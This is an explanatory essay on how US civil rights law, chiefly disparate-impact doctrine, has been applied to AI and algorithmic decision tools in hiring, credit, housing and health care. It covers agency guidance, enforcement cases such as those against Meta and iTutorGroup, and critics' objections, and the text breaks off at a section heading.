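# Governing AI through civil rights enforcement: agency guidance, disparate-impact liability and the alternatives

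## What civil rights law forbids and how it is enforced

Civil rights law in the United States forbids discrimination in employment, housing, lending, health care and programmes that receive federal money. Congress passed most of the statutes between 1964 and 1990, before companies used machine learning to sort applicants, and it has passed no comparable statute for artificial intelligence. In the early 2020s federal agencies began to apply these laws to AI, largely through guidance, in which agencies publish their interpretations of the law. They also relied on disparate impact, a doctrine under which a practice can be unlawful because of its effects even if nobody meant to discriminate. Since 2025 the federal government has been retreating from that doctrine, while Colorado, New York City and the European Union have written rules specifically for AI systems.

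In a hypothetical case, an employer receives 2,000 job applications, 1,000 from each of two racial groups, A and B. It buys a program that scores each résumé by how closely it resembles those of past employees who did well, and a recruiter reads only the résumés that score above a cut-off. The program is not given applicants' race, but it passes 300 applicants from group A and 180 from group B. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a Harvard Law Review chapter, recounts a similar problem at Amazon, which discovered in 2015 that a résumé-screening algorithm it had built but not put to use marked down applications from women.

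Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main civil rights statute on jobs, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is the federal agency that enforces it. According to the EEOC's text of *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, the statute covers employers with fifteen or more employees, their agents, employment agencies and unions. It forbids discrimination based on the protected traits of race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. It has no exemption for software, so an employer that sorts applicants by algorithm has the same duties as one that sorts them by hand. The duties of the company that built the program are less clear, because Title VII covers a developer only if it counts as an employer's agent or an employment agency.

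### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait, and it requires proof of intent. The case would be simple if a manager had told the vendor to mark down group B, but the evidence is usually less direct. The textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* describes the procedure courts use for indirect evidence. Rejected applicants must first show that they belong to a protected group and were qualified, and that the job stayed open or went to someone outside the group. The employer then has to offer a legitimate reason for the rejection, and an employer that uses a screening program can answer that the résumé scored below the cut-off. To win, the applicants must prove that the employer's reason is a pretext.

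Hiding race behind a neutral trait does not shield an employer or a lender from liability. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, opposes disparate-impact liability. Yet it accepts, in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), that a lender who picks a neutral trait because it tracks a protected one discriminates on purpose. A trained model can arrive at the same proxy without anyone picking it. The Harvard chapter raises the question of whose intent would then matter: that of the people whose past decisions became the training data, the developer's staff, or the users.

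A disparate-impact claim does not require proof of intent to discriminate. A disparate impact is an unequal effect of a neutral practice on a protected group, and it is unlawful if the practice is not justified or if a less discriminatory alternative was available. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids only intentional discrimination, so disparate-impact liability exists only where a statute, or a regulation made under one, creates it.

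### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

Under Title VII, applicants must first identify a particular practice, here the résumé score and its cut-off, and prove that it causes an unequal effect. Showing that a workforce has few people from group B is not enough. Courts make the comparison with people who were qualified and available for the job, not with the general population, and also ask whether the gap is statistically significant. If the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, applicants may challenge the whole process as a single practice. This exception could matter a good deal for a model that combines hundreds of features into one number.

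If the applicants succeed, Title VII requires the employer to prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The statute defines "demonstrates" as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion, so an employer whose evidence only balances the applicants' evidence loses on this issue. The burden is heavier than in a disparate-treatment case, where the employer need only put forward a reason. Our employer would want a study showing that people with high scores do the job better. It can also avoid having to prove business necessity by showing that the program did not cause the gap.

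If an employer proves business necessity, the burden returns to the applicants, who can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt it. For software, lawyers often call this alternative a less discriminatory algorithm. It might be the same model without one feature that contributes to the disparity, or a different model of similar accuracy.

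The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) gives a simpler example. An employer hires only people at least six feet tall to work in its stockroom, which excludes far more women than men. The employer argues that workers must reach the top shelves, and the applicants respond that shorter workers could use step stools. Each side has carried its burden, and the applicants win because step stools would meet the employer's need without excluding so many women.

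A statistical gap alone therefore does not violate the law, and the Congressional Research Service reports that observers consider disparate-impact cases difficult to prove. Plaintiffs who prove disparate impact under Title VII also cannot recover the damages available for disparate treatment, although a court can order the employer to change the practice and award back pay.

An employer cannot solve the problem by adding points to group B's scores. Title VII forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or set different cut-offs, on the basis of race or another of its protected traits. If a résumé score counts as such a test, the employer has to change the test itself.

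### From agency reading to statute

The 1964 Act forbade discrimination without defining the word, and agencies gave it the broader meaning before any court did. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *The Origins of Disparate Impact and How it Works* traces the idea to a 1964 rule under Title VI, the part of the Act that covers recipients of federal money. The rule barred methods of administration that "have the effect" of discriminating. Title VII expressly allowed professionally developed ability tests, so long as employers did not design, intend or use them to discriminate. Southern companies that had openly discriminated against Black workers began to adopt such tests. The EEOC responded with guidance in 1966 and 1970 that required a test to measure qualities relevant to the particular job.

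In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Duke Power's job requirements violated Title VII. The company, which ran a generating plant in North Carolina, required a high school diploma and passing marks on two aptitude tests for any job above the lowest tier. It had introduced the tests on the day Title VII took effect. Black applicants met these requirements at much lower rates than white applicants, in large part because the state had given them worse schooling, and the company could not show that either requirement was related to job performance. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Title VII reaches beyond open discrimination to any practice that is "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Employers could still use tests that were reasonable measures of job performance.

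*Griggs* supports two accounts of the purpose of disparate-impact doctrine. The first is that it detects hidden intent through visible results, which fits the timing of Duke Power's tests well. The second is that it removes barriers that perpetuate past injustice, whatever the employer intended, which fits the Court's remarks about schooling. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* finds both purposes in the doctrine and suggests that the concern with past injustice has faded over time. The difference matters for software, which can reproduce past patterns even when no one intends to discriminate.

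In 1978 the EEOC, the Labor and Justice Departments and the Civil Service Commission adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC now plans to withdraw. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the guidelines require an employer whose selection procedure has an adverse impact to carry out a formal validation study to show that the procedure relates to the job. The guidelines also contain the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact.

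For the résumé program the arithmetic is short:

- Group A: 300 of 1,000 pass, a selection rate of 30%.
- Group B: 180 of 1,000 pass, a selection rate of 18%.
- Ratio: 18 ÷ 30 = 0.60.

The ratio of 0.60 is well under the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. Group B would have needed a pass rate of 24%, or 60 more passes, to reach it. The ratio gives the applicants evidence for the first part of their case, but it does not by itself make the program unlawful, because the questions of business necessity and alternatives remain. The four-fifths rule also does not appear in Title VII.

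Spiropoulos, in *Defining the Business Necessity Defense to the Disparate Impact Cause of Action*, describes early Supreme Court decisions that placed a heavy burden on employers and later ones that moved away from it. The decision least favorable to workers was *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), which required the employer only to produce some evidence of a justification and put the burden of persuasion on the workers. Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII and put the burden of proving business necessity back on the employer. The Act requires courts to assess alternative practices under the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. After 1991, disparate-impact doctrine in employment no longer depended on how judges or agencies read a general ban on discrimination.

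### Which law covers what

Outside Title VII, the legal basis for disparate-impact liability varies widely, as does whether a person who is harmed can sue without waiting for an agency to act.

| Area | Statute | Main federal enforcers | Standing of disparate impact | Can individuals sue on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Title VII | EEOC; Justice Department for state and local employers | In the statute's text since 1991 | Yes, after a charge to the EEOC |
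| Jobs (age) | Age Discrimination in Employment Act | EEOC | Recognised by the Supreme Court, 2005 | Employees can; courts differ on applicants |
| Jobs (disability) | Americans with Disabilities Act | EEOC; Justice Department for state and local employers | In the statute's text | Yes, after a charge to the EEOC |
| Housing | Fair Housing Act | Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD); Justice Department | Recognised by the Supreme Court, 2015 | Yes |
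| Credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB); Federal Trade Commission; bank regulators | Accepted by some lower courts; never decided by the Supreme Court; rejected in the CFPB's regulation since July 2026 | Disputed |
| Federally funded programmes | Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Whichever agency provides the money | Only in regulations, which several agencies have now repealed | No |
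| Health care | Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act | Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | Not in the text; unsettled in the courts | Unsettled |

The housing entry rests on *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), in which a Dallas non-profit challenged how Texas distributed tax credits for low-income housing. The Fair Housing Act does not mention disparate impact, but the Court held that an antidiscrimination law covers it when the text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actor's state of mind, and when that reading fits the law's purpose. The deciding phrase was "otherwise make unavailable", since a landlord can make a flat unavailable to someone without meaning to.

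The same decision narrowed the claim it recognised. Under its "robust causality requirement", plaintiffs must show that the policy they challenge caused the disparity. The Court also urged judges to dispose quickly of claims that fall short (Carpenter, 2024, *The Fair Housing Act (FHA)*). Plaintiffs who win can recover more than under Title VII, because the Fair Housing Act provides for actual and punitive damages.

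In credit, the *Inclusive Communities* test now weighs against disparate-impact liability. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to "discriminate against" applicants on listed grounds and has no phrase like the one in the housing law. The Federal Reserve Board read disparate impact into the Act in 1977, relying on legislative history. That reading stayed in Regulation B, the Act's main regulation, for almost half a century, until the CFPB, which had taken over the regulation, removed it in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* cites fifty years of congressional, judicial and regulatory authority against the change. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that it is unclear whether courts will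 follow the CFPB. The Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in 2024, so judges owe the new interpretation no more deference than the old one.

Title VI gives an individual the weakest ground for a lawsuit. *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) arose because Alabama offered its driving-licence test only in English. The Court held that the statute forbids only intentional discrimination, and that private plaintiffs cannot sue to enforce the agencies' disparate-impact regulations. It did not decide whether those regulations were valid. For more than twenty years afterwards, a federal agency could act against a hospital or a school district over unequal effects, but the people affected could not sue over them.

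That left enforcement to the agencies, which have been giving up that power. The Department of Justice (2025) deleted disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December 2025, the Education Department (2026) and HHS followed in July 2026, and HUD (2026) proposed the same in August. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) concludes that people with disparate-impact claims based on race or national origin are now "effectively without recourse" under Title VI.

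HHS enforces Section 1557, which prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money (HHS, 2026). The section takes its prohibited grounds and enforcement mechanisms from older statutes, including Title VI, and courts disagree about whether patients can sue over disparate impact.

### What binds whom

Enforcement under Title VII usually starts when one person, such as a rejected applicant, files a charge with the EEOC, which investigates and tries to settle the matter. If that fails, the EEOC may sue a private employer, or the applicant may sue alone. The EEOC cannot impose fines, and it could not sue until 1972 because Congress had removed that power from the 1964 bill.

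The documents that agencies and courts produce carry very different legal weight. A statute binds everyone it covers until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. A regulation also has the force of law if it falls within the power Congress gave the agency. Agencies normally have to publish a proposal and consider public comments before they adopt or repeal a regulation. This slows them down but doesn't require them to do what the comments ask. The CFPB received roughly 64,500 comments on its credit rule, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

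A regulation can also add duties that a statute's general ban on discrimination does not spell out. HHS's 2024 rule under Section 1557 requires health providers and insurers to make reasonable efforts to identify their uses of patient care decision support tools, as the American College of Radiology explains.

A settlement binds only the parties to it. In 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its algorithms steered housing advertisements to Facebook users by race. Meta quickly settled and agreed to build a second system to rebalance who saw the advertisements, but the settlement created no precedent that other advertising companies would have to follow.

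Guidance does not bind courts or employers, but employers often follow it because it indicates what the enforcing agency is likely to pursue. An agency can usually withdraw it without a public comment period. Courts often cite the Uniform Guidelines but need not follow them, even though the guidelines are in the Code of Federal Regulations and employers have treated them as law for decades. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026) told the EEOC that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, but its opinion does not bind the courts either. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that liability under Title VII would remain without the guidelines.

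The EEOC had little choice but to rely on nonbinding guidance. Title VII lets it issue procedural regulations, on matters such as how to file a charge, but not binding rules on what counts as discrimination. It can make such rules under the age and disability laws. For race and sex, if the EEOC wanted to tell employers how to treat a résumé-screening program, it could publish its reading of the statute, then bring cases and hope that judges agreed.

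## The case for policing AI with civil rights law, and how US agencies did it

The EEOC began publishing its interpretation of the law on hiring software under Charlotte Burrows, who chaired it from 2021 to 2025. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) accepts that nobody in 1964 imagined a machine scoring a résumé, but argues that Title VII still covers it because the requirement that a test relate to the job applies to any screening device.

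This neutrality spares agencies from having to decide what counts as AI. The EEOC grouped keyword scanners, chatbots, video-interview software and personality games under the label "algorithmic decision-making tool". Agencies could also start without waiting for Congress.

Chiraag Bains, a civil rights lawyer who worked in the Biden White House, makes the argument at greater length in the Leadership Conference's 2026 report. Much of his argument is about proof. Companies often keep their training data and model designs secret, and some models are too complex for their own developers to explain. A rejected applicant has little chance of showing which factors such a model used, let alone that anyone intended the result. Disparate-impact doctrine allows the applicant to start from the model's results instead.

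The doctrine also covers unintended bias. Bains's earlier Brookings article, *The legal doctrine that will be key to preventing AI discrimination*, gives the example of an algorithm from the health company Optum, which hospitals used to pick out patients who would benefit from extra care. The algorithm used health care costs as a measure of illness. Black patients had generated lower costs than equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care they needed. Neither Optum nor the hospitals had any reason to want this result, and the algorithm did not expressly use race, so a claim of disparate treatment would probably have failed. A disparate-impact claim would instead depend on whether cost was a good enough measure of need and whether a better one was available. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who published the problem in 2019, did find a better measure. Predicting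 a combination of health and cost reduced the disparity by 84%.

Burrows's main emphasis is on whether a test measures anything useful. Her example is the trucking company Stan Koch & Sons, which rejected women drivers because of a strength test. The company had no evidence that the test related to the job, and many of the women had already done the work successfully. In 2021 the EEOC secured a $500,000 settlement. An employer that has to justify its résumé software in the same way will find out whether the software works, which helps the employer and all of its applicants. Burrows calls this one of the few legal incentives to ensure that automated hiring systems perform as advertised. However, the trucking case didn't involve AI, and she cites no comparable win in a case that did.

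Supporters also expect the threat of a lawsuit to change behaviour before anyone sues. Developers can usually build several models of similar accuracy for the same task, some with smaller unequal effects than others, and liability gives them a reason to compare the models and find the fairer one. Bains adds that a disparate-impact claim can give plaintiffs access to a company's records, where they may discover that the model used race or sex after all. He also predicts that competitors will beat companies that use biased AI. That prediction weakens the case for liability, which would matter much less if competition reliably had this effect.

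Neither Burrows nor Bains thinks existing law is enough. Burrows calls it "not a complete answer" but one of the few tools available until Congress acts. The Brookings article calls disparate-impact protection a "patchwork". Courts have weakened several of the statutes, enforcement depends on which party holds the presidency, and large areas of life have no disparate-impact statute of their own, including criminal justice, education, health care and the sale of goods and services. The Optum algorithm, perhaps the best example of the problem, was used in health care.

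Bains therefore asked Congress for a new statute that would cover any use of AI that affects people's rights and opportunities, let individuals sue, and give the agencies more money. Ideally, he wrote, it would also make deployers test their models for unequal effects and look for less discriminatory alternatives. This would add a product rule to civil rights liability. Congress had shown some interest in 2022, when a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a privacy bill with a disparate-impact provision, but the drafters of the successor bill removed the provision in June 2024.

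### What the agencies issued

The EEOC opened an initiative on AI and algorithmic fairness in October 2021, and other agencies followed with their own documents. The agencies have since withdrawn or taken down most of the nonbinding ones.

| Date | Document | Law it relied on | What it asked of companies | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | EEOC document on disability and software | Americans with Disabilities Act | Offer accommodations; avoid tools that reject disabled people who could do the job | No |
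| May 2022, September 2023 | Two CFPB circulars on credit denials | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Give applicants the specific, accurate reasons | No, though the underlying duty to give reasons is |
| April 2023, April 2024 | Joint statements by four and then nine agencies | Each agency's existing statutes | Obey existing law; no new steps | No |
| May 2023 | EEOC document on adverse impact | Title VII | Compare selection rates, question vendors, reduce unequal effects | No |
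| April 2024 | Two HUD documents on tenant screening and advertising | Fair Housing Act | Screen on relevant and accurate records; test who sees adverts | No |
| May 2024 | HHS rule on patient care decision support tools | Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act | Find tools that use protected traits and reduce the risk of discrimination | Yes |
| August 2024 | Six-agency rule on automated home valuations | Dodd-Frank Act | Adopt quality controls, including for compliance with discrimination law | Yes |

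### Hiring software

The EEOC's *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms* (2022) identifies three common ways an employer could violate the Act by using software. The employer might fail to provide a reasonable accommodation, such as an oral version of a timed keyboard test. The software might "screen out" a person who could do the job, with an accommodation if the law requires one. Or the employer might use the software to ask about disabilities, or to conduct what amounts to a medical examination, before making a conditional job offer.

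Screening out differs from the group comparison in our résumé example because it can happen to one person. A chatbot that rejects everyone with a long gap in employment may reject somebody who stopped work for medical treatment. A video-game memory test may measure memory well for most people and still fail a blind applicant with an excellent memory. Employers cannot solve this by comparing average scores, because disabilities vary so much. The EEOC warned that a vendor who calls a tool "bias-free" has typically checked it for race and sex bias, which does little to rule out disability bias. Even if a study shows that a test predicts performance in general, the test may be inaccurate for a particular disabled person.

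The EEOC went on to suggest that employers measure the necessary abilities directly rather than infer them from an applicant's similarity to successful workers, as the résumé program does. It also suggested telling applicants in advance which traits a tool measures, how it measures them and how to request an alternative. These were "promising practices", and an employer could ignore them without breaking the law. But if an applicant requested an accommodation by telling the vendor about a medical problem, and the vendor did nothing, the EEOC considered the employer likely to be responsible, even if the employer didn't know about the request. The Justice Department published its own document on disability and hiring technology alongside the EEOC's.

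A year later the EEOC turned to race, sex and the other Title VII traits. Its *Select Issues* (2023) treats an algorithm that makes or informs hiring decisions as a "selection procedure" under the 1978 guidelines, so the four-fifths rule applies to it as it does to a written test. The EEOC advised employers to ask vendors whether they had checked for unequal selection rates and which standard they had used. An employer could still be liable if the vendor's answer was wrong.

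The four-fifths rule can miss real differences when an employer screens many people. Suppose the résumé program passed 300 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 250 of 1,000 from group B. The ratio of the pass rates is 25% ÷ 30%, or 0.83, which satisfies the rule. But if the two groups had the same chance of passing, a gap this large would arise only a little more than 1% of the time, well below the 5% level that courts typically use. The EEOC therefore told employers that it might not accept compliance with the rule as enough to show that a procedure was lawful.

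In the most novel part of the document, the EEOC warned that failing to adopt a less discriminatory algorithm "considered during the development process" could create liability. Applicants have to identify the alternative themselves, so a discarded version in the developer's files could be valuable evidence for them. An employer that buys a finished program may never learn that such a version existed.

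The document covers only the first step of a disparate-impact case. It explicitly leaves aside whether a tool validly measures the traits a job requires, which Burrows considers the central question. It also lacked the institutional backing of a vote by the EEOC's members. The chair approved it, but members do not vote on technical assistance of this kind, as the employment law firm Littler pointed out at the time.

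### Credit, housing and health care

The CFPB relied on a different part of civil rights law, one that does not involve comparing groups. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant specific reasons. Some lenders had begun to use models too complex for them to identify those reasons. Under the CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a lender cannot lawfully use a model for credit decisions if it cannot explain those decisions accurately. Lenders can use software that estimates after the fact which factors mattered, but only if they can check that the estimates are right.

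In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) addressed lenders that explain a credit decision by ticking the nearest reason on a standard form. If a model rejects an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate explanation. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop. The circular interpreted lenders' existing legal duties and did not impose new ones.

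The CFPB's circulars come closer than any other non-binding document to a rule about how companies may build AI. Courts have also regarded the duty to give reasons as a deterrent to discrimination, on the theory that lenders behave better when they must explain their decisions. But the notice an applicant receives does little to help detect disparate impact. The lender must name the factor that counted against the applicant but need not explain how or why it did, and one person's notice doesn't show how the model treats other groups.

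Much of the housing guidance concerned who is responsible when tenant screening discriminates. Hundreds of companies screen tenants for landlords, and together they earn about a billion dollars a year. Many provide a score or recommendation and leave the final decision to the landlord, who may know little about how the software works. HUD (2024) argued that both can be liable under the Fair Housing Act. A landlord remains responsible after outsourcing the screening, and a screening company can be liable if its score or choice of criteria contributes to a discriminatory decision. A disclaimer in the contract generally protects neither. HUD cited two federal court decisions that had accepted claims against screening companies in some circumstances, but acknowledged a later ruling in one of the cases that the plaintiff had not proved its claim against the company.

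According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Issues Guidance on Applicability of the Fair Housing Act* (2024), HUD considered overbroad screening by credit history, eviction history or criminal records especially likely to have an unjustified discriminatory effect, including screening that ignores individual circumstances. For example, an eviction record may appear in a report even if the tenant won the case. HUD recommended that landlords use only relevant and accurate records, tell applicants why they were rejected and let them correct mistakes.

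The companion document, HUD's *Guidance on Application of the Fair Housing Act to the Advertising* (2024), dealt with online platforms that choose which users see an advert. HUD advised platforms to handle housing adverts through a separate process, remove targeting options that relate to protected traits, and regularly test who actually sees the adverts. Much of this resembled what Meta had already agreed to in its settlement with the Justice Department.

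HHS went further than the other agencies by writing a regulation. Its 2024 rule under Section 1557 forbids hospitals, insurers and other recipients of federal health money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers anything used to support clinical decisions, from a machine-learning model to a paper flowchart. The rule also requires these organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. HHS gave them until 1 May 2025 to comply with these two duties.

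The rule does not ban medical tools that use race or sex, since there are clinical reasons for some of them to do so. It also does not set a numerical limit like the four-fifths rule. What counts as reasonable depends partly on an organisation's size and resources and on what the developer has told it about the tool, so a small clinic would not have to do as much as a large hospital system.

The rule's main weakness is that the duty to search depends on a tool's inputs. Optum's algorithm caused harm by predicting cost, without using race, so a hospital that searched only for tools with race among their inputs would have missed it, although the rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply. A rule based on unequal results would have caught more tools of this kind, but it would have required hospitals to collect and analyse much more data.

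The only other binding rule in the programme, which took effect in October 2025, was narrower. Six financial and housing agencies required lenders to adopt quality controls for software that estimates home values. The controls must cover compliance with discrimination law, among other things. As Bains explains, the concern was that software trained on human appraisals could reproduce lower valuations in Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

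### The joint statements

The best-known documents of the period placed the fewest demands on companies. In April 2023 the heads of the CFPB, the EEOC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's civil rights chief announced that existing law applies to automated systems as it does to other practices. FTC chair Lina Khan put it more bluntly in the CFPB (2023) press release, saying, "There is no AI exemption". Chopra, Clarke and colleagues' *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* traces discrimination to skewed data, to models that people cannot inspect, and to developers who misjudge how customers will use their products. It does not tell companies how to address these problems, and a closing note describes the statement as unenforceable.

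A year later, five more departments signed an expanded version: Education, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development, and Labor. The Justice Department described this as a "whole-of-government approach" and linked it to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had directed agencies to use their powers against discrimination by automated systems. The EEOC's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), as the new version was titled, included the same note about enforceability.

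The 2024 statement also lists what each agency had done, making it a useful record of the programme at its height. Most of the entries are guidance, proposed rules or internal policies. The Labor Department had gone a little further by changing its reviews of federal contractors to require documents that would help it identify discrimination by AI in recruitment and hiring. The Justice Department listed a brief it had filed in a private housing case. The FTC had ordered some companies to destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected, but that is a privacy violation, not discrimination. The list includes no lawsuit in which an agency had proved that a model had an unlawful disparate impact.

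### The enforcement cases

The agencies won settlements, and the largest change to an AI system came from the Justice Department's 2022 case against Meta, which the department called its first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The case concerned three parts of Facebook's advertising business. Meta let advertisers choose or exclude audiences using traits related to race, sex and other protected characteristics. It also offered a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and the department alleged that this tool took protected traits into account. Finally, the complaint alleged that the delivery algorithm Meta used to select which members of the chosen audience would see an advert also relied partly on those traits. A landlord could therefore aim an advert at everyone in a city and still reach mostly white users.

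Brookings describes the suit as a disparate-treatment case, because Meta had deliberately classified users by protected traits. The complaint made that claim but also alleged that the algorithms had an unlawful disparate impact. The parties announced a settlement on the day the department sued, so no judge decided either claim. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to stop using the similar-audience tool for housing adverts. It also agreed to build what it called the Variance Reduction System to correct the delivery algorithm.

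The Variance Reduction System adjusts who sees an advert to better match the audience the advertiser chose. Suppose a landlord's chosen audience is half women. Each time Facebook has space to show a user an advert, it holds an automated auction. An advert's chance of winning depends partly on what the advertiser will pay and partly on Meta's prediction of how the user will respond. Those predictions can gradually skew the audience, so that women make up only 35% of the people who see the landlord's advert. Once enough people have seen it, the system compares the actual audience with the chosen one and finds a gap of 15 percentage points. It then raises or lowers the advert's value in later auctions to narrow the gap, and measures again as more people see the advert.

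The system makes the same comparison for race. Facebook does not ask users their race, so Meta estimates it from surnames and postcodes, using census statistics. The Variance Reduction System receives totals for the whole audience, not any individual user's estimated race.

In January 2023 the Justice Department and Meta agreed on targets for reducing the gap between the audience an advertiser chose and the audience that actually saw the advert. By the end of that year, the gap had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of the housing adverts covered by the targets when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race. An outside reviewer would check the results, and the court would oversee the agreement until June 2026. Few other remedies in this field have been so precise. But reducing this gap does nothing about a landlord who chooses a skewed audience to begin with. The settlement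 addressed that separately by limiting the targeting options Meta could offer for housing.

The EEOC's case against iTutorGroup was much simpler. The company hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the EEOC's 2022 complaint, iTutorGroup programmed its application software to automatically reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and the software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants. One of them discovered the rule by submitting two applications that differed only in date of birth. The company rejected her when she gave her real date of birth, then offered her an interview when she gave a more recent one.

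In 2023 iTutorGroup settled for $365,000, less than $1,825 per rejected applicant, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to stop asking applicants for their dates of birth, to adopt new policies and training, and to invite the people it had rejected to apply again. News reports often called this the EEOC's first AI discrimination settlement. However, the software was an ordinary filter, and the case would have been much the same if a clerk had sorted the applications by age. The discrimination was intentional, so the EEOC did not need to rely on disparate impact.

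The FTC's case against Passport Automotive, which ran car dealerships near Washington, D.C., involved no algorithm. The FTC alleged in 2022 that the company added unexpected fees to advertised prices and let its staff mark up the interest rates on car loans. Black customers paid about $291 more in interest on average as a result, and Latino customers about $235 more. Passport agreed to pay $3.38 million for refunds and to set up a programme to control the mark-ups.

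The case mattered for AI because the FTC relied on its general power over unfair business practices as well as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Khan and two other commissioners argued that discrimination can meet this test. The FTC's power covers most of the economy, so this theory could fill many of the gaps that Brookings identified, including the sale of ordinary goods and services. In the 2023 joint statement, the FTC warned that companies might break the law by using automated tools with discriminatory impacts.

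Passport settled, so no court ruled on whether unfairness includes discrimination. But Brookings reports that a federal judge in Texas held that the CFPB's similar power over unfair practices does not extend to discrimination in financial services, and that the government appealed.

The FTC came closer to challenging an AI model's performance in December 2023, when it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. Rite Aid's system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. But the FTC treated the company's failure to take reasonable precautions as the unfair practice, so it did not have to show that the system failed a disparate-impact test. This case also ended in a settlement.

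Much of the litigation over disparate impact and AI came from outside the federal agencies. The recent cases Bains collects are mainly private lawsuits, including those against Workday and SafeRent, in which federal agencies filed supporting briefs. He also describes a $2.5 million settlement in July 2025 between Massachusetts and the student lender Earnest, which the state had accused of using a model that disadvantaged Black and Hispanic borrowers. Only one federal case, the complaint against Meta, directly alleged that an algorithm had an unlawful disparate impact, and it settled at once. By January 2025, no federal agency appears to have obtained a court ruling on whether a predictive model's unequal effect was justified, or on whether its developer should have used a less discriminatory one.

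## The case against liability without intent

Critics were attacking disparate-impact liability decades before anyone applied it to an algorithm, and most of their case has little to do with software. They define discrimination as treating a person worse because of a trait such as race. By that definition, an employer that gives every applicant the same test for reasons unconnected with race has not discriminated, even if some racial groups pass less often than others. They argue that holding the employer liable anyway makes it track the race of the people it selects, a practice they think civil rights law should be ending.

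### Almost every criterion has unequal effects

Gail Heriot, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues in *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal* (2020) that it is hard to name a real job qualification that doesn't disadvantage some group. Title VII covers every religion and national origin as well as race and sex, so there are many groups to compare. In an interview with Richard Hanania, *The Law that Banned Everything*, she points out that requiring a college degree favours Unitarians over Baptists and requiring experience in a doughnut shop favours Cambodian Americans. She used to offer $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who could find an exception. Left-handedness seemed to be one until she learned that some ethnic groups train their children out of it.

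A neutral test can also show statistically significant gaps between groups by chance. If an employer runs 20 independent group comparisons on such a test at the usual 5% significance level, the probability of finding at least one significant gap is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

If nearly every practice is suspect until the employer justifies it, officials have to choose which cases to pursue. Heriot objects to the "extraordinary discretion" this gives the EEOC. Employers cannot avoid all unequal effects, so they have to guess which ones the agency will challenge. A Federalist Society article also criticizes the agency's guidance for shifting with its majority. The article cites a 2024 lawsuit in which the EEOC challenged the retailer Sheetz for screening applicants by criminal record, while stating that it did not accuse the company of acting on race. Somin (2024) argues that the doctrine has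 spread so far that it unconstitutionally hands Congress's lawmaking power to agencies.

"Presumptively illegal" overstates the doctrine's effect. Applicants must first prove that a particular practice caused a significant gap among qualified people, and a doughnut shop could easily justify asking for doughnut experience. Even according to the Federalist Society article, plaintiffs file comparatively few disparate-impact claims each year. The point about discretion is harder to answer. If most practices have some unequal effect, liability depends heavily on how strictly officials and judges treat the employer's justification, and Title VII does not define "business necessity".

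### Causes outside the company

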